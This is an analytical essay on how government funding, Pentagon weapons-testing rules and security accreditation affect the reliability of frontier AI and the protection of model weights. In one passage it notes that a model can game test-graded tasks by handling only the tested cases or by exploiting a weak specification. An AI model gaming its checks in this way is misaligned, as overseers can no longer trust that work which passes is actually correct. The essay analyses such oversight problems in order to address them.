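In late 2025 ARIA abandoned the training and later moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the skills he had planned to pay for would now arrive "by default". This is unusually direct evidence of what developers would have built anyway, because a government funder had money ready to spend and decided that developers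 didn't need it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, had already written machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. It now pays some teams to build verified components and others to attack them, much as HACMS did. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, now runs ARIA. ARIA was still taking proposals in autumn 2026, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

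It isn't yet clear how much AI has reduced the cost of verifying a real system. Dalrymple said only that AI "may" make the process faster and cheaper, and ARIA asked in its 2026 call for proposals which ambitious systems researchers could verify today.

ARIA could still influence frontier models through its tools, which it plans to release for free. Developers need difficult tasks to train their models on, and tasks graded by a proof checker are stricter than those graded by software tests. A proof has to cover every case, while a model can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they include. Dalrymple thinks developers will want such tasks, and using them would cost little. A model could still exploit a weak specification, as the program that always outputs 0 does.

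### Why neural networks are harder to specify

Neural networks, the programs inside every modern AI model, are much harder to verify than a kernel. Engineers can state exactly what a kernel should do, even if it takes many pages. For example, they can specify that the camera software may never write to the memory that holds flight commands. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for a chatbot, because a rule like "never help with a poisoning" depends on what counts as help, and the same facts about a chemical could be useful to a doctor or a murderer.

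Even when a rule is exact, proving that a large neural network follows it can be very hard. Programmers build most software from separate functions, which they can verify one at a time. A large network's behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together, and no engineer decided what any one of them should do.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's updated plan, proposes a way around this for networks that control physical equipment. For a power grid, engineers look for a formula that measures how far the grid is from a stable state, then prove that the controller always makes that number fall. The proof shows that the grid will not drift away from stability, without anyone having to predict its exact behavior. AI can find the formula, which is the hard part, while a small, trusted program checks it. But the method needs a measurable goal, such as a stable grid voltage, and there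 is no comparable measure for a chatbot's answers.

For now, a government can more realistically ask for proofs about the ordinary software around an AI model than about the model itself. The HACMS teams built a verified "geofence" that overrode any command that would have taken the aircraft outside a set area, whether the command came from an attacker or a software fault. A similar fence could contain a drone flown by a neural network, even if nobody could prove anything about the network.

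## Military rules on testing and human judgment

The Pentagon's rules require testing and some human control of weapons, though it seldom asks for mathematical proof that a weapon will behave as intended. Its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and a revised version took effect in January 2023. A supplier that must satisfy the directive before selling a weapon has a reason to build AI that behaves predictably. How much this affects frontier developers depends on which systems the directive covers and whether anyone runs the tests.

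### What the directive requires

The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected, though it may find and rank possible targets and steer itself to the chosen one.

The people who command and operate either kind of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what it may attack, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense and other reporters when the revision came out.

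The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, also noted the omission. A flexible standard has some merit, since a gun that has seconds to stop a missile can't be supervised in the same way as a drone that hunts vehicles for an hour. But an engineer can't design a product to be "appropriate", so the testing rules probably matter more to suppliers.

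Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. The table shows how the rules apply to six hypothetical systems.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank an operator has picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that picks its own tank | Yes | Autonomous, with no exception |
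| Gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, and uses no physical force |
| Program that ranks targets for an officer | No | Probably outside the directive, because the program isn't a weapon |
| AI agent that breaks into enemy computers | No | Outside the directive, which exempts cyber capabilities |

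Ranking targets and breaking into computers are much closer to what frontier models do than flying a drone is, so the directive's testing rules probably don't cover the military uses that matter most to frontier developers.

### One drone, from design to update

Suppose a company wants to sell the Army a drone that circles for up to 40 minutes, looks for tanks and dives on one. An officer marks a square on a map, selects "tanks" and launches it. The drone counts as autonomous because "tanks" is a general class of target. If the officer had to pick out a particular formation of tanks first, the drone would be semi-autonomous and wouldn't need senior review, even if the hardware were identical.

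Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They check that the drone will stay within its square and its 40 minutes, and that if it can't, it will break off the attack or ask the operator. The design must account for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, so the company might program the drone not to attack a tank parked beside a bus. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

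Tests have to be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Testers might jam a drone's radio, set out plywood tanks, hide real ones under branches and try to hack the software. They also look for behaviour nobody expected, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone with new data, since the enemy will change its decoys.

The directive contains no pass mark. It asks for unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and leaves the thresholds to officials. Suppose they will accept at most one wrong attack in 1,000. If testers see no wrong attacks in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the drone meets the limit when

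0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 2,995 trials, or 150 days at 20 flights a day. Simulated flights can replace many of the real ones, and the directive encourages simulation for testing later changes, but they help only if they include the things that confuse the drone in the field.

Before the Army can field the drone, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief on the panel, which examines the test results, the controls, the operators' training and a final legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, but that waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

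A year later, the company installs a better program for recognising tanks. Testers have to confirm that the update hasn't weakened any critical safety feature, and may have to test any new "operating state". If the drone has five states (launch, search, track, attack and abort), engineers can list every permitted move between them and check what triggers it. If the new algorithm differs substantially from the approved one, the senior officials have to review the drone again. The company therefore has good reason to keep its updates small and their effects easy to trace.

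### Why language models fit these tests badly

Nobody can list a language model's operating states in the same way. The same model may translate a radio message and draft a supply plan, and its answer depends on everything in its instructions and the conversation so far.

Testers can easily run enough trials, because they can put thousands of questions to a model in an hour. Choosing the questions and marking the answers is much harder. A model that translates 2,995 messages correctly may still write bad supply plans. Two experienced officers may also disagree about whether a plan is bad, whereas testers can see at once that a drone has attacked a bus.

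Developers also replace their models often. A new model can be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, so the armed forces would have to repeat the tests on every job they use it for.

The directive requires tests to verify that AI in a weapon is robust, but it leaves CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to issue guidance on how to run them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is true of the test methods.

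CDAO has mostly tested language models used outside weapons on particular tasks. Scale AI's 2024 framework, for example, used questions written by military experts. In a trial that CDAO reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three models that summarised medical notes and gave medical advice. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A developer could learn a lot from such a list, but it does not set a standard that a model must meet before the Pentagon will buy it.

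DARPA is funding research on better ways to test AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will succeed or fail. If researchers could calculate how far success at translation carries over to supply plans, the armed forces could learn far more from a few thousand trials than they do now. Another DARPA program, SABER, is meant to build a team that attacks battlefield AI to find its weaknesses, for instance by corrupting its data or fooling its cameras. Neither program requires suppliers to pass a test, so for now both are more likely to improve the Pentagon's knowledge than developers' models.

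### An order to update the directive

In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November.

The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It requires agencies to prioritise research on all four properties. Trump also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and asked for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI. Standard methods could matter more to suppliers than the list of properties, because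 a developer can run a published test on its own model before it bids.

Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer can easily meet that condition by supplying a fixed version of its model, as developers already do for businesses that build software on their models. But the memorandum also orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, to close the gap with what the public can use, and a model frozen to keep its test results valid will soon be out of date.

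The Pentagon's partial answer for ordinary software is to test it every time it changes. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 instruction that connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and release new code. The same approach could reveal some of the tasks on which a new language model does worse than the old one, if someone has written tests for them.

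The instruction also requires programmers who use AI to treat AI-written code as "unverified input", get a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These precautions are sensible, but they put the burden on the programmers, so an AI developer can still sell the Pentagon a model that writes careless code as long as someone checks the output.

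### Speed as a requirement

By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, which also required "any lawful use" wording in contracts, listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. It set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from law. It also told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't do quite what people intend.

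Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a criterion for choosing suppliers. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a precise target for speed but only a general one for reliability. The Pentagon itself has struggled to meet the 30-day target, as the long wait for ChatGPT Mil showed.

Under the directive, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major weapons and decides how much retesting an update needs. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He argued that much of its work was redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds,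 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The armed services still run their own tests, but the cuts weaken the outside check on them. An Army test team works for a service that may already have promised the weapon to its troops, whereas the central office has no weapon of its own to defend.

Hegseth's most concrete case for speed was a memorandum of September 28, 2026, on weapons that stop drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials can give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A service can't repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon reissued the guidance in November as a "corrected copy",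 according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

The concern about delay is reasonable, because soldiers waiting for an approved jammer are exposed to the drones it would stop. Accepting another service's test results saves time without losing evidence, provided both services will use the weapon in the same way. Interim approval is riskier because once troops depend on a weapon, few officials will want to take it away, even if the remaining tests go badly.

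The military's plans for human control are changing too. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a revised guide to choosing targets that describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the guide also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon responded that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts are compatible, since the guide describes the future and the Pentagon was describing current practice.

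### What Congress has asked for

Congress has shown more interest in testing than Hegseth has. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, which makes it harder to skip a senior review without Congress knowing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act, finished in June, would turn much of the directive into law. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add that operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon must supply enough data for them to monitor it. The draft would also set testing criteria, ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour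 and near misses. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

One clause would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which could affect how suppliers design their models. Engineers can log which rule a simple program applied, but a neural network has no such rule to log, and the reasons a language model writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer. A supplier that could produce reliable records would have an advantage, so the clause might encourage research into how models reach decisions.

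The central test office would have to make sure all these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, with far fewer people than it had two years ago. None of the draft is law yet. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act as still awaiting negotiation and passage, with an uncertain future after the elections.

### Would commanders demand predictable AI anyway?

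Weaker rules may not matter much if commanders refuse to use systems they can't predict. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle can kill a commander's own troops, so commanders have a stronger reason than any regulator to want it to work. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum reflects some of this thinking, since under it the delivery of a system counts as a success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely.

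Microsoft's augmented-reality headsets for the Army show that users' complaints can change a product. In a 2022 field test, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then withheld most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets, and the Army paid Microsoft to develop a redesigned version. This is fairly good evidence of steering, because Microsoft changed the design for a military customer after a bad test. (The redesign didn't save Microsoft's contract.)

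Soldiers notice within hours if equipment gives them a headache, but a rare failure is much harder to spot. If a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights, a commander who has used it 50 times has only a 5% chance of having seen a mistake. He will probably trust the drone and tell its maker that he is satisfied. Commanders may want predictable weapons but be unable to tell which ones are predictable unless someone has first run thousands of trials.

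People also get used to tools they can't fully predict. Military staff use GenAI.mil heavily, although every language model on it sometimes produces made-up facts. Most of the staff are probably doing office work, where a mistake does little harm. The danger is that they carry the same trust into planning and targeting, where Maven's users already work very fast.

The critics of weaker rules have the better argument about suppliers. Apollo's chip makers improved their processes because engineers could reject a delivery and explain exactly what was wrong with it. A company told only that its AI should be "robust" will choose its own test, probably one it can pass. Anthropic set a stricter limit than the Pentagon required when it kept its ban on autonomous weapons, but a government can't count on every supplier to do that, particularly after excluding Anthropic.

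Mandatory tests would affect drones and other weapons most, because the armed forces are almost the only customers for them. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative, though Congress hasn't approved it. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, saying that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". No commercial customer will pay for a drone that can recognise plywood tanks while its radio is jammed, so the drone's maker, usually an integrator such as Anduril, has to build that capability to the military's standard.

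Frontier developers would work on general reliability without any military rule, because banks and hospitals already pay for models that make fewer mistakes. The Pentagon could still get them to improve on military tasks, such as reading a garbled report or admitting that two sources conflict, by publishing tests of those tasks and refusing to buy models that fail. Meeting such tests would cost developers little, and the tests would cover the uses that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

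## Classified deployment and the security of model weights

Tests and usage rules stop protecting anyone once thieves have a copy of a model's weights. They can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests, filter the answers or cut them off. They can also train away the model's refusals with little effort.

Stealing a model's weights is also far cheaper than training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone with the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A developer can't recall stolen weights, and at least one leading model had leaked by the time RAND published its report.

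### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. They then defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, a log of who opened sensitive files |
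| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, eight independent layers of defence |

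The limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large files. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes of weights in 27 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, copying them would take 23 days, but the model could still send out about 250,000 tokens of text per second. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

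The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. They disagreed about the top level, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone and others thought nothing would stop a determined major power. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### From a commercial cloud to a classified network

Government accreditation is much older than these levels and has a different purpose. The main process for civilian cloud services is FedRAMP. A company traditionally starts by choosing a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a breach could do. It documents how it meets that baseline's security requirements, an independent assessor tests them, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The company must then keep reporting and fixing flaws.

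The Pentagon adds its own requirements and sorts cloud services by Impact Level. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information, Level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information such as personnel records, and Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 covers data classified as secret. Top secret systems have a separate approval process.

A developer that sells a model through a commercial cloud can serve civilian agencies by putting another copy of the weights in a part of the cloud reserved for government. Amazon or Microsoft already has approval for the buildings, machines and network, so the developer mainly has to show that its own software is secure. Some further checks could qualify that copy for Level 4 or 5.

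Moving to Level 6 is harder because the secret network is separate from the public internet. Staff have to bring in the encrypted weights on a drive or send them through a device built for transfers between networks. They check that nobody has altered the file and scan the accompanying software for malicious code. Engineers also remove anything that depends on contacting the developer, such as automatic updates. An official then authorises the system, and officers can use it from terminals on the secret network. When the developer releases a better model, staff have to bring in the new weights the same way.

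### The copies that accreditation misses

After this process, the original weights are still on the developer's own servers. Accreditation covers the system that handles government data, including its copy of the weights, but it need not cover the developer's training computers, offices or researchers' laptops. RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights from a less secure copy, however well the owner protects the others. A foreign spy would therefore probably target the developer's copy rather than the Pentagon's.

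Classified deployment even adds one more copy to steal, though it is probably among the hardest to reach. (RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes US intelligence agencies.)

Accreditation can still improve a developer's own security, because its engineers learn to work under strict rules and the developer may use the same tools elsewhere. Compliance with FedRAMP's high baseline is only one of dozens of measures RAND lists for SL4, and it protects the original weights only if the developer applies it to the systems that hold them.

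The government would have its own reason to protect a model's weights if the model were trained on classified data. MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon plans to let companies do this in accredited data centres. Such a model could reveal an agent's name to someone without the right clearance, so the Pentagon would have to guard its weights like a secret document. But the added protection would cover only the specially trained version, not the commercial model it started from.

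### Briefcases at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain America's nuclear weapons. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories use the model on a closed network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects they would study.

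The laboratory said in late August that the Venado computer had moved to the classified network "earlier this year", but Vox reported that it moved in August. If Vox is right, o3 was on the machine for about three months before the move, while scientists were using it for a wide range of other research.

OpenAI would have had little reason to carry its weights to Los Alamos without a government customer, since businesses normally use its models through the cloud. Cloud access would not have worked for the Venado supercomputer because the laboratory had always planned to put it on a secure network, as an official explained in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025),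 so it may have valued official goodwill as well as the work.

The arrangement changed where one copy of OpenAI's model ran and how that copy was transported. But OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April, so other copies were already serving ChatGPT users from ordinary data centres. The armed guards did not protect those copies, and there is no public evidence that the laboratory asked OpenAI to secure them better.

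### What prompted Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic's own security commitments cover much of what accreditation misses. In a September 2023 policy, the company promised to strengthen its security as its models became more dangerous. It introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The protections required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. They were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, so they are closest to RAND's SL3.

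The timing suggests that procurement had little to do with the new security measures. Anthropic promised them more than a year before it announced plans to put Claude on classified networks, and the model's abilities triggered them. Anthropic was already working with national security agencies by May 2025, and the agencies may have welcomed better security, but there is no sign that they required it.

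Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, since a rival that stole them could sell the same product without paying for the training. They have less commercial reason to guard against a foreign intelligence agency, which might use stolen weights to attack power grids without competing for customers. The developer would bear little of that harm, so it will probably spend less on stopping spies than the public would want. Government buyers could therefore improve weight security most by strengthening protection against states.

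### A law that covers the developer's own systems

In Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system. The Pentagon must put the framework's requirements into its contracts with companies that develop, store or host this AI.

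The law therefore applies to the developer's training computers as well as the Pentagon's copy of the model. It directs the Pentagon to prioritise the most capable AI systems and to make the strictest requirements similar to those for national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls the law "an important first". The Pentagon is also supposed to build on its existing program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, which would give it a way to check compliance.

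But the law sets no deadline for the framework itself. It required a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives developers an argument against the most expensive measures.

According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, AI cybersecurity is a safety issue on which Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree. Developers may still be unwilling to pay for it. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so a security rule that cost 1% of its revenue would cost more than those contracts bring in. A developer in that position might stop selling to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon required only measures that developers already had, they would comply, but their model weights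 would be no safer.

The framework could have the most effect if it set standards somewhat above developers' current practice and the government helped pay to meet them. It could also matter more to a company such as SpaceX, which has much more government business to lose.

### Standards for high-security data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft a year later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the draft analyses threats to the facilities where companies train and run AI, and recommends basic protections. One gap in existing standards is that they rarely recommend enough protection against spies who pick up signals leaking from equipment, except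 at classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

NIST's draft doesn't require developers to do anything. But Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's series of security publications, so the draft's recommendations could eventually become contract conditions.

Much of the more ambitious work has come from outside government procurement. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 specific controls that a company could introduce within 6 to 12 months. RAND paid for the work with its own income and philanthropic gifts.

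The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is developing a standard for the fifth level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, with contributions from security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, mainly to protect models that can automate AI research.

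The draft would put weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. The enclave's wiring would be too slow for a thief to copy the weights out quickly, even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, much as OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos. This could make it very hard to train one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data.

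Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on another processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so buyers have to request them well in advance. The Pentagon's orders for AI chips are probably too small to change NVIDIA's plans, but the developers are among its most important customers.

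Government contracts might help developers most with vetting staff, which a company can't do as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need classified contracts or new laws to get adequate vetting. A developer might accept a small contract for that reason alone. Its engineers would also practice running models on isolated networks. Thiergart's group plans to map the Pentagon's Level 6 requirements onto its own standard.

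The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice at frontier developers falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), and predicts that AI will automate much of AI research before any developer reaches it. Protecting model weights at SL5 would still leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that an employee can give away a valuable training method in a brief conversation.

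### Approval in three months

After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026, newer AI suppliers said the Pentagon had cut the approval process for its classified networks from 18 months or longer to less than three. The claim appears in a Reuters article that Republic World republished as *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The figure is unofficial, and suppliers hoping to replace Anthropic had a reason to say they could be ready quickly.

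The two numbers may also measure different things. Vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance alone took 18 months. A newer company that runs its model in Amazon's approved cloud may avoid much of that work because Amazon already has the buildings and cleared staff, so the Pentagon could approve the company's software in three months without skipping any checks. Officials may also have prioritized these applications after the break with Anthropic left them short of models.

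There is also good reason to suspect lower certification standards. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth treated certification as an obstacle to remove. The president also called for faster adoption in his June memorandum, although it requires security tests, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to reach staff on an unclassified system, so three months for a classified one would be very quick.

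Both explanations are probably partly right. The Pentagon could show how much each contributed by publishing the number of requirements it waived and the known flaws it accepted for each system. If it did cut corners, the main danger is to its own data and to the copies of the weights on its networks. The developers' other copies are as safe as before, because the slower process didn't protect them.
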